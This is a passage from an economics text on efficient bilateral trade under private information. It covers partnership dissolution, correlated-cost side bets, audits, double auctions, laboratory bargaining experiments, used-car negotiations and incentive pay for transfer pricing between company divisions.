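Sometimes only one party needs to commit early. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade under Sequential Revelation*, Liu, Lu and Shi (2026) prove that an efficient, incentive-compatible rule with a balanced budget exists when the buyer joins knowing its value and the seller joins before learning its cost. In the uniform example, the buyer's expected profit must average 16.7, which is the entire expected gain from trade, so the seller expects only to break even when it joins. The result can fail when the buyer's information also affects the seller's cost.

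### Shared ownership

The theorem assumes that one party owns the item at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) instead covers people who own an asset together and want one of them to take it over, as when a couple divorces or children divide an estate. If the partners' values for the asset are independent and have the same distribution, an efficient, voluntary and balanced rule always exists when they own equal shares, but never when one person owns everything.

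A sole owner can only sell, so overstating an asset's value can only improve the owner's terms. A partner with a half share might end up selling or buying, and overstating gets it better terms as a seller but worse terms as a buyer. When the partner is equally likely to sell or buy, the two effects cancel, and the rule doesn't have to reward it for being honest.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for two partners whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. An efficient rule gives the asset to the partner with the higher value, so a partner with value $v$ receives it with probability $v$. As $v$ rises, the partner's expected payoff from the rule rises at rate $v$, while the worth of its original share $q$ rises at rate $q$. The partner therefore gains least from taking part when $v = q$. If it gains nothing there, it must gain $(v-q)^2/2$ at any other value. Averaging over $v$ and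 adding the same amount for the other partner gives a required profit of

$$\frac{q^3 + (1-q)^3}{3}.$$

The expected gains are 1/6 whatever the shares are. If the asset can be worth up to 100 to each partner, the figures are:

| Larger partner's share | Expected gains | Profit required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 16.7 | 24.3 | 7.7 |
| 79% | 16.7 | 16.7 | about zero |
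| 60% | 16.7 | 9.3 | none |
| 50% | 16.7 | 8.3 | none |

A partnership of two can end efficiently as long as neither partner owns more than about 79 percent. This covers 58 percent of the possible ways to divide ownership between two partners. With four partners, 93 percent of the possible divisions allow an efficient end.

Cramton and colleagues also describe a bidding game that achieves this. Two equal partners submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder takes the asset and pays the other the difference between the bids. In the uniform example, a partner with value $v$ bids $v^2/200$ in equilibrium, so partners with values of 60 and 30 bid 18 and 4.5. The losing bidder receives 13.5 for a half share it values at 15, so it loses 1.5, but before the bidding it expected to gain 6.2.

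Many partnership agreements instead let one partner name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. This isn't fully efficient, because the partner naming the price generally doesn't name their own true valuation.

The US Federal Communications Commission once proposed to award cellular telephone licences by lottery. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants should have joined together and used the bidding game before the draw, when each in effect owned an equal share of the licence. After the draw, the winner would be the sole owner, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would apply to any resale.

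The weakness of this remedy is that a sole owner who already knows how much it values the asset would first have to sell part of it, which is another trade with private information. If the seller has yet to produce the item, there may be nothing to share.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extend the question to two people and two different assets. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separately, and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether an efficient rule can exist depends on how ownership and the type of asset fit together:

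| Initial ownership | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person owns both | impossible | possible |
| Each person owns one | possible | impossible |

"Possible" here means that an efficient rule exists for some distributions of values. Suppose two firms each own one patent. Either patent alone is worth at most 10 to either firm, but the pair is worth between 100 and 120. The firms could treat the pair as a single asset that they own equally and use the bidding game. If their values for the pair are independent and have the same distribution, each firm expects to get at least half of what the pair is worth to it. That is at least 50, compared with at most 10 for the patent it puts in.

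When one person owns both assets and they are complements, splitting them up is never efficient, so the other person should buy both or neither. This is the original problem again. With substitutes, the owner may do better by selling one asset and keeping the other, and so needs less compensation for taking part. Some of these results depend on allowing the second asset to be a burden, as when a patent carries maintenance fees. If the two assets are identical and one person owns both, no efficient rule is possible.

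### Correlated costs

The theorem assumes independent costs. If a common cause affects both costs, each party's report is evidence about the other's cost. A rule can then use side bets to discourage lying.

Take Myerson's example with $V = 100$, in which each cost is equally likely to be 0 or 80, but suppose the two costs are the same 60 percent of the time. Under the split rule, a party with no cost who is honest expects $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 10 = 34$. If it claims a cost of 80, it expects $0.6 \times 90 = 54$, so the lie gains it 20. Now require anyone who reports 80 to take a bet that pays 40 if the other party also reports 80 and costs 60 if the other reports 0. For a party whose cost really is 80, this bet breaks even:

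$$0.6 \times 40 - 0.4 \times 60 = 0.$$

For a party with no cost, the other party is more likely to report 0, so the same bet loses

$$0.6 \times 60 - 0.4 \times 40 = 20.$$

The bet removes the gain from lying. If both parties are honest, every worthwhile trade happens, nobody expects a loss, and the money balances on average, though not in every case. When both costs are 80, an outsider must pay 80 even though there is no trade. When only one cost is 80, the party with that cost earns 10 from the trade and loses 60 on the bet.

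The weaker the correlation, the larger the bets have to be. If the costs are the same only 51 percent of the time, a party that reports 80 has to risk losing about 395 on a trade worth at most 100. The bets work only if the parties are risk-neutral and can afford to pay their losses.

McAfee and Reny developed payments of this kind in 1992 for costs that can take any value in a range. In Satterthwaite and colleagues' restatement of the rule, the seller receives the buyer's reported value whenever they trade, so honesty is a dominant strategy for the seller. The buyer's payments include a bet on the seller's report that makes honesty the buyer's best choice and leaves all the expected gains to the seller, though a fixed side payment could divide them between the two.

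Satterthwaite and colleagues consider the rule impractical. Its payments depend on exactly what the traders believe about one another, which nobody running a market is likely to know. A buyer who fails to trade can also lose money, and the rule may need a large subsidy in some cases even if it needs none on average.

### Risk aversion and wealth

A risk-averse person has less reason to overstate under the split rule, because overstating gives up a good chance of a modest profit for a smaller chance of a larger one. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 cares about the square root of its profit, so that quadrupling the profit only doubles its satisfaction. If $V = 100$ and the buyer is honest, with a uniformly distributed cost, this seller does best by reporting 40, while a risk-neutral seller would report 53.3. The overstatement disappears only as risk aversion becomes extreme, and Chatterjee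 and Samuelson showed that the sealed-offer game then approaches full efficiency.

Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, prove a more surprising result about goods that people will pay more for when they are richer. In their simplest example, a person with money $m$ has satisfaction $m$ without the item and $(1 + \theta)m$ with it, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and only that person knows it. Suppose the seller and the buyer each have 100 dollars. They toss a coin, and the winner takes the item and all 200 dollars.

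The seller's expected satisfaction stays at $100(1+\theta)$, since the coin toss gives it $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 200(1+\theta)$ on average. The buyer's rises from 100 to $100(1+\theta)$. Neither party reports anything, so neither can lie. The outcome is also efficient, meaning that no alternative would make one party better off without hurting the other. Having the item makes money more enjoyable, so it makes sense for the same person to have both.

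Garratt and Pycia prove that if people are risk-averse, the goods are of this kind, and private information affects people's satisfaction only slightly, then efficient, voluntary and balanced rules exist for every division of the initial money except possibly one. The scope for efficient trade shrinks as preferences approach those that Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed.

The coin toss may give the item to the person who cares less about it, so this kind of efficiency is different from trading exactly when the net profit is positive. The result also doesn't cover the two-cost example, where the item is worth a fixed sum of money to the buyer that doesn't grow as the buyer gets richer.

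### Checking the costs

Private information stops being a problem if someone can check the reports. Suppose an auditor checks a fraction $a$ of completed trades and fines a party $k$ times the amount by which it overstated. Since each unit of overstatement gains half a unit under the split rule, honesty is then a dominant strategy when

$$a\,k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the fine only equals the overstatement ($k = 1$), the auditor has to check half of all trades. If the auditor checks one trade in ten, the fine has to be at least five times the overstatement. A seller with a cost of 30 who reported 53.3 would then owe at least 117, more than the item yields. A small supplier may be unable to pay that much, and a larger fine wouldn't deter it. The company or government also has to pay for the audits, although it needs to check only the trades that happen.

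Another approach is to reimburse only costs that a party can document. A party with genuine invoices for 30 can't prove a cost of 50, and it has no reason to hide invoices, because reporting a lower cost would only reduce its payment. This works best when the party has paid the costs before the decision to trade.

Many costs have no invoice for an auditor to check. A supplier's main cost may be the profit it gives up by turning away another customer. A division can also assign more of its shared overheads to one product, which raises that product's recorded cost without any false entry. If an auditor can't measure the true cost accurately, heavy fines will sometimes punish honest parties, who may then prefer not to trade.

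Reimbursing documented costs can also raise those costs. The theory treats $c_S$ and $c_B$ as fixed, but real suppliers can work more or less efficiently. Under the split rule, a supplier with perfectly audited costs is reimbursed for each extra dollar it spends, while its share of the net profit falls by only half a dollar. Like contractors on cost-plus contracts, it has little reason to economize.

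### More traders

With many buyers and sellers of the same item, a rule can set the price without using the reports of the people who trade. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, gives a rule that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy on both sides and loses at most the least valuable profitable trade.

Suppose $V = 100$, four sellers have costs of 10, 30, 45 and 80, and four buyers have costs of 5, 40, 50 and 70, so the buyers' values are 95, 60, 50 and 30. Matching the highest values with the lowest costs gives three worthwhile trades, worth 85, 30 and 5. The rule first tries a price of 55, the midpoint between the next buyer's value of 30 and the next seller's cost of 80. This price is too high for the third buyer, who should trade but values the item at only 50.

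The rule therefore drops the third pair and uses its reports to set prices. The first two buyers pay 50 each and the first two sellers receive 45 each. The market loses a trade worth 5 out of possible gains of 120, and the organizer keeps 10. If the last seller's cost had been 65 instead of 80, the midpoint would have been 47.5, and all three pairs would have traded at that price.

None of these traders can gain by lying. A buyer who trades at 50 can't lower the price, because it depends on the third pair's reports. The third buyer could get an item by claiming a value of 55 or more, but it would then pay 55 for an item it values at 50.

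The rule gives up the least valuable worthwhile trade to set the price for the others, so with only one pair, no trade happens. The rule can also lose a lot in a slightly larger market. Suppose three sellers have costs of 1, 2 and 100 and three buyers have costs of 1, 2 and 3. The rule makes only one of the two worthwhile trades, and the trade it loses is worth 96. In the trade that happens, the buyer pays 98, the seller receives 2 and the organizer keeps 96. *SBBA* criticizes the rule because the organizer sometimes gets almost all the gains, and presents a double auction in which the buyers' payments always equal the sellers' receipts.

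Simpler auctions also work well in large markets, even though some traders misreport. In the auction that Satterthwaite and Williams studied, everyone trades at the highest price that matches supply with demand. Sellers report honestly, but a buyer whose bid sets the price would pay less by overstating its cost. As the market grows, each bid is less likely to set the price. Bids and offers also lie closer together, so a buyer that overstates even slightly can fall behind someone else and lose the trade.

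Satterthwaite and colleagues report that with $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers, buyers misreport by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$, while the share of gains lost shrinks at least as fast as $1/m^2$. The losses fall faster because small misreports block fewer trades, and each of those trades is worth little. Satterthwaite and colleagues also extend McAfee and Reny's bets to this market and compare the two approaches when costs and values are correlated:

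| Traders on each side | Possible gains | Share lost in the simple auction | Loss to a buyer who doesn't trade under the betting rule | Largest subsidy the betting rule may need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 7.9% | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 2.90 | 1.6% | 0.40 | 3.90 |
| 8 | 6.08 | 0.26% | 0.32 | 7.98 |
| 16 | 12.46 | 0.06% | 0.27 | 16.20 |

Amounts are in units of the standard deviation of individual costs and values. The betting rule loses no trades, but it may need a subsidy larger than all the gains from trade. With 16 traders on each side, the rule would avoid a loss of less than a tenth of one percent.

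The results are similar when costs are independent. With uniform priors, one buyer and one seller can realize at most 84 percent of the possible gains. Cramton and colleagues cite a result by Gresik and Satterthwaite that six traders on each side can realize 99.3 percent.

Complete efficiency still requires a subsidy in a large market. With uniform costs and $V = 100$, Le and colleagues' formula implies that the total subsidy averages close to 25, however many traders there are. The subsidy per trade therefore falls as the number of trades grows, and the largest deficit the payer might have to cover also approaches 25.

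These rules all require several traders who regard the items as interchangeable. They don't help when one division makes a component that fits only another division's product, or when a house has only one interested buyer.

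## How people bargain when costs are private

Laboratory experimenters can assign each person a cost, so they know which trades are worthwhile and how much each person overstates. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer people's costs from what they offer, accept and refuse. Both kinds of evidence show that people overstate their costs and lose worthwhile trades, though often not in the way the theory predicts.

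### Sealed offers in the laboratory

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter ran eight experiments with the sealed-offer game for *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Their subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour broadly matched the linear equilibrium, one of the game's many equilibria. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two more experiments, with priors that give traders reason to misstate heavily. Individual buyers' and sellers' offers again stayed close to the linear equilibrium over 50 rounds.

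Sopher and Sopher (2012), in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, tested the standard case, with the seller's cost and the buyer's value each spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the basic version, 18 people played 49 rounds with randomly changing partners. With $V = 100$ and the buyers' bids converted into reported costs, the lines that best fit their offers are approximately

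$$r_S = 11 + 0.91\,c_S, \qquad r_B = 14 + 0.87\,c_B.$$

In the linear equilibrium, a party on either side with cost $c$ reports $25 + 0.67c$. As the theory predicts, low-cost parties overstated the most, but by less than predicted. A typical seller with a cost of 30 reported 38 instead of the predicted 45.

Smaller overstatements should save trades. If the bargainers had all followed the fitted lines, they would have realized about 93 percent of the possible gains. They actually realized 73 percent, less than the 84 percent expected in the linear equilibrium. Offers varied around the lines, which loses some trades, but the variation seems too small to explain the whole gap between 93 and 73 percent. These figures are rough because Sopher and Sopher ran only one session of each version and called their draft preliminary.

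### Talking before making offers

In theory, talking first shouldn't raise the gains above 84 percent of the possible gains in the standard case, because that limit applies to every way of bargaining, including those that begin with a conversation.

People often bargain more efficiently when they can talk. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that talking raised efficiency above equilibrium levels, especially when people met face to face. *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) had some pairs talk in person and others write to each other, and found 98 percent efficiency when people could communicate.

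Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to pairs who agree on a single price that reflects both parties' valuations. Suppose a seller truthfully reports a cost of 30, a buyer truthfully reports a value of 60, and they agree that both will write down 45. Neither then has a reason to write anything else, since a seller who asked 46 would lose the sale. The seller might be tempted to lie earlier, by claiming a cost of 50. Pairs can exceed the equilibrium limit only if some people pass up profitable lies or fail to notice them.

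The timing of the conversation mattered in Sopher and Sopher's experiment, where people typed messages to each other:

| Version | People | Rounds | Typical report, seller's cost 30 | Typical report, buyer's cost 40 | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equilibrium | – | – | 45 | 52 | 84% |
| No talk | 18 | 49 | 38 | 49 | 73% |
| Talk before learning costs | 20 | 29 | 37 | 46 | 81% |
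| Talk after learning costs | 20 | 30 | 51 | 57 | 70% |

People who talked before learning their costs could discuss only how they would behave in general, and they then reported more honestly. Those who talked after learning their costs overstated more. Sellers in this group also asked 1.4 more on average when the buyer's value was 10 higher, apparently because some information came out in the conversation and they used it to raise their price.

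Trust may help explain why talk works for some pairs and not others. In *Trust and truth* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2006), pairs of strangers played a prisoner's dilemma and then bargained through sealed offers. Communication made bargaining much more efficient when both had cooperated in the dilemma, but had no significant effect when one had defected. Cooperators revealed their valuations honestly 64 percent of the time to a partner who had also cooperated, and 6 percent of the time to one who had defected. Their rate of outright deception rose from 7 percent with cooperators to 53 percent with defectors.

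A real market provides similar evidence. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach messages to price offers on its desktop version, but not in its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two platforms in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that negotiations broke down 14 percent less often among people who used the new option. The effect grew over four weeks, and repeat users' messages became more alike, which suggests that people were learning how to use them.

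Sopher and Sopher also tested a formal agreement proposed by the game theorists Adam and Ehud Kalai. Two people who both opt in report their true positions and divide the net profit equally. This is the split rule, except that both parties learn the true cost and value after the trade, so they can divide the real profit. When people could opt in before learning their costs, the share of gains rose to 87 percent, or 90 percent if they could also talk. When they had to decide after learning them, it was 82 percent without talk and 84 percent with it.

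On average, only 55 percent of pairs opted in. People with very low costs may have had a good reason to refuse, because they can gain when both sides overstate.

### Honest and naive traders

Suppose $V = 100$, costs are uniform, and the seller knows that the buyer always reports honestly. If the seller chooses the report that maximizes its own expected profit, the two realize 89 percent of the possible gains, compared with 84 percent when both overstate in the linear equilibrium. The buyer's honesty increases the total profit, but the seller's average profit rises from 7.0 to 11.1 while the buyer's falls from 7.0 to 3.7.

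In other cases, honest traders can make the outcome less efficient. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, studied a game equivalent to one where $V = 100$ and each party's cost is 10 or 70 with equal probability. If everyone is strategic, the split rule has one fully efficient equilibrium, in which low-cost parties report 30 and high-cost parties report 70. Every trade then goes ahead except the one between two high-cost parties, which would lose money.

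The high-cost party makes no profit in that equilibrium, so it gains by overstating if some low-cost opponents honestly report 10. By reporting 90 instead of 70, it can still trade with an honest opponent and earns 20 instead of 10. It loses its trades with strategic low-cost parties, but it earned nothing from those. The strategic parties lose the 20 they would have earned from each trade. The efficient equilibrium therefore fails if even a small share of low-cost parties are honest.

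Possajennikov and Saran tested whether honest traders disrupt efficient bargaining by sometimes matching people with a computer that always reported honestly. People knew the chance of meeting a computer but not when they had met one. Efficiency didn't fall, and in some versions it rose, but only because the computers were honest, not because people behaved differently. Even without computers, people never reached full efficiency, so there was no efficient equilibrium to disrupt.

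In other sessions with the same rules, people stated their cost or value instead of naming a price. This made some people more honest, perhaps because a false statement then felt like a lie, but the change was too small to affect efficiency. Meeting face to face raised efficiency, though not to 100 percent, because some people still misrepresented their positions.

People were less honest when they could gain more by lying, and they adjusted their offers based on what happened in earlier rounds. Possajennikov and Saran reproduced most of these patterns with a model in which people start with limited strategic reasoning and then learn from experience.

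Average offers near the linear schedule in the earlier experiments don't show that individuals had reached an equilibrium, because a mix of Crawford's one-step bargainers, who overstate more than in equilibrium, and two-step bargainers, who overstate less, could produce the same average. Possajennikov and Saran point out that, with uniform priors, a group with three two-step bargainers for every one-step bargainer would report exactly the equilibrium amount on average. Such a group would also realize about 82 percent of the gains, close to the equilibrium figure.

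Crawford also shows that the way a rule is presented can matter for such people. The honest version of the linear equilibrium, in which a mediator does the overstating, gives equilibrium players the same result as the split rule. With uniform priors, one-step and two-step parties also report honestly under it, but they behave differently under the split rule itself:

| Both parties are | Share of gains under the split rule | Share of gains under the honest version |
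|---|---|---|
| One-step | 50% | 84% |
| In equilibrium | 84% | 84% |
| Two-step | 92% | 84% |

The honest version removes both groups' mistaken beliefs about the other side's offers, which helps one-step parties and hurts two-step ones. Two-step parties can exceed 84 percent under the split rule because that limit applies to parties who correctly predict each other's behavior. A designer who knew what mistakes people would make could therefore sometimes exceed the theorem's limit, although people in real groups make different mistakes.

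### Exaggerating when it doesn't pay

If people overstate their costs only because it pays, they should stop when it no longer does. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) tested this by paying each party a bonus equal to half the reported net profit. The bonus and the half share from the split rule together gave each party the whole reported profit, as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments do, so honest reporting was a dominant strategy.

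In Parco and Murphy's experiment, forty students played 50 rounds each with changing partners. The seller's cost was uniform between 0 and 100, and the buyer's value was uniform between 0 and 200. An earlier experiment by Parco and Rapoport had used the same payments but described the price and the bonus separately. Parco and Murphy instead told the students simply that a seller would earn the buyer's offer minus the seller's cost, and a buyer would earn the buyer's value minus the seller's offer. They also told the students that their own offers affected only whether a deal took place, not what they earned from it.

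| | No bonus | Bonus described separately | Simpler description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that traded | 54.4% | 60.4% | 67.7% |
| Share of possible gains, excluding bonuses | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The simpler description made people more honest, so confusion explains part of the overstatement in the earlier experiment. But still only 22 percent of sellers' offers exactly matched their costs, and about 40 percent exceeded them by more than 5. In the second half of the experiment, a typical seller with a cost of 30 asked about 43.

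Parco and Murphy suggest that people have an entrenched, perhaps even "hard wired", belief that they should bargain strategically. The students became more honest with practice, which fits a habit that people slowly unlearn. Some may also have cared about the other side's earnings. Three buyers bid honestly when their value was below 100, but bid less than their value when it was higher. At those higher values, a low bid was unlikely to lose the trade, but it reduced what the seller earned.

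A simpler explanation for part of this is that the penalty for overstating is small. Against an honest buyer, a seller with a cost of 30 who asks 43 loses a trade about one time in fifteen, and each lost trade would have earned the seller less than 14. Overstating therefore lowers the seller's earnings by an average of 0.4 per round, out of expected earnings of 72. Few people would notice such a loss within 50 rounds. This doesn't explain the five sellers who exaggerated so much that they gave up substantial earnings.

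Three students acting as sellers did the opposite. They regularly asked less than their costs, apparently to invite buyers to bid more than their values and collect larger bonuses. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make this collusion possible, although nobody in the experiment could arrange it openly.

### Used cars and hidden valuations

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured losses in a market where professionals bargain with their own money. American car dealers buy used cars from other dealers, rental companies, banks and manufacturers at wholesale auctions. Each seller sets a secret minimum price. More than two-thirds of the time, the highest bid falls short of that price, and the seller and the highest bidder then take turns making offers. Larsen had records of about 265,000 such negotiations, including failed ones.

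The bids in the auction made it possible to estimate what buyers were willing to pay. To learn about the sellers, Larsen used their first response to the auction price. A seller who accepts a price $p$ must value the car at no more than $p$, and a seller who walks away must value it at no less than $p$. A seller who makes a counteroffer could be in either group. If $A(p)$ is the share of sellers who accept, $Q(p)$ is the share who walk away and $F_S(p)$ is the share who value the car at no more than $p$, then

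$$A(p) \le F_S(p) \le 1 - Q(p).$$

For example, if 30 percent of sellers accept 7,000 dollars and 20 percent walk away, then between 30 and 80 percent value the car at 7,000 dollars or less. Repeating this calculation at many prices puts limits on the whole distribution of sellers' values without assuming that anyone plays a particular equilibrium.

Larsen then used the revelation principle to describe the bargaining as a direct mechanism and compared it with the best possible rule. The results are ranges because the sellers' values are known only within limits:

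| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Loss compared with the best voluntary, balanced rule | $377–1,123 | $223–834 |

About 35 percent of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

Even the best voluntary, balanced rule would lose some gains because of private information, but only about 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation. That unavoidable loss is probably no more than a few percent of the gains here, compared with 16 percent in the uniform example. One likely reason is that most of these pairs had a worthwhile trade to make, since the buyer had already outbid everyone else.

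This means that the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't make most of the loss inevitable. Private information may still have caused more than 9 to 59 dollars of it, because the two sides might have completed many of the failed trades if they had known each other's values. Larsen suggests that the dealers may have settled into a poor equilibrium or that alternating offers may be an inefficient way to bargain. The best rule may also be unrealistic, because it can be complicated and requires everyone to know the distributions of values.

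### Splitting the difference between offers

When real bargainers split the difference, they usually split it between their offers. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021), Keniston, Larsen and colleagues examined offer sequences in seven settings: wholesale used cars, injury insurance claims, a Spanish television game show, auto rickshaw rides in India, housing, international tariffs and eBay. In all seven, people were especially likely to propose the midpoint between the two most recent offers.

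If a seller asks 200, a buyer offers 160 and the seller comes back with 180, the seller has proposed splitting the difference. This gives the parties equal profits only if both have exaggerated by the same amount, even though it looks fair. Suppose the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's value is 60. If the seller asks 58 and the buyer offers 40, the midpoint is 49, which earns the seller 19 and the buyer 11. If the seller had asked 70, the midpoint would have been 55, earning the seller 25 and the buyer 5.

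Keniston and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a midpoint offer than one slightly better for them. Sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint after an extremely low offer from the buyer, which may restrain exaggeration. In some settings, buyers responded to a seller's first price by offering half of it, as if splitting the difference between that price and zero.

Keniston and colleagues show that such offers can be part of an equilibrium, but so can many other patterns. They explain why people consider the midpoint fair by looking at what can be inferred from a refusal. If a buyer turns down 100 and a seller turns down 50, a cautious observer can conclude only that the buyer's value might be as high as 100 and the seller's cost as low as 50. The potential profit is then 50, and a price of 75 divides it equally. The true profit may be much smaller, or there may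 be none.

### Pricing between divisions of one company

The case closest to the original example is a component trade between two divisions of the same company. The company can base the transfer price on the supplying division's cost or let the divisions negotiate it, and the same calculations apply either way.

Suppose head office can check the supplying division's cost and sets the price at that cost plus a fixed markup. The receiving division, whose own cost remains private, decides whether to buy. Any trade with a net profit smaller than the markup then fails. With $V = 100$ and uniform costs, the results are:

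| Markup over checked cost | Share of gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 90% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 50 | 50% |

A markup of 25 loses the same trades as the linear equilibrium of the split rule. A company that can check one division's costs and keeps the markup below 25 can therefore do better than any voluntary, balanced rule with two private costs. Fixed overheads have the same effect as a markup if accountants include them in the cost of each unit. If the supplier's extra cost is 30 and its share of overheads is 20, the price is 50, and a division that values the component at 45 will not buy it.

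If head office can't check the supplying division's costs, the division can set a cost-based price by choosing what cost to report. It is then in effect making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the share of possible gains from trade that the divisions realize falls to 75 percent.

Negotiation lets both divisions use what they know, and the laboratory results suggest it can work well if the managers talk and trust each other. Ellingsen and colleagues' results also suggest that one betrayal could undo this, which matters for managers who deal with each other repeatedly. Divisions that trade several components may do better by negotiating over all of them together. In the experiments in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), people often traded the efficient set of items even without knowing the details of each other's positions, but this depended on being able to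 make deals on bundles. More information helped when there was little profit to divide, but could backfire by encouraging people to take more risks.

A company can also change what its managers want. Suppose it pays each manager according to their own division's profit plus a fraction $\lambda$ of the other division's. Overstating a cost by one unit still moves half a unit of profit between the divisions, but the manager now gains only $(1-\lambda)/2$ from it, and also bears part of the other division's loss when a trade fails. With $V = 1$ and uniform costs, repeating the earlier derivation gives a linear equilibrium in which each manager reports

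$$r(c) = \frac{2c}{3} + \frac{1}{4 + 2\lambda},$$

and the divisions make every trade with a net profit of at least $(1-\lambda)/(4+2\lambda)$. With $V = 100$, this gives:

| Weight on the other division's profit | Smallest net profit that trades | Share of gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 84% |
| 1/4 | 16.7 | 93% |
| 1/2 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

If each manager's pay gives the other division's profit half the weight of their own, more than four-fifths of the loss disappears. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each party cares only about its own profit. The drawback is that part of each manager's pay then depends on how well the other manager runs their division.
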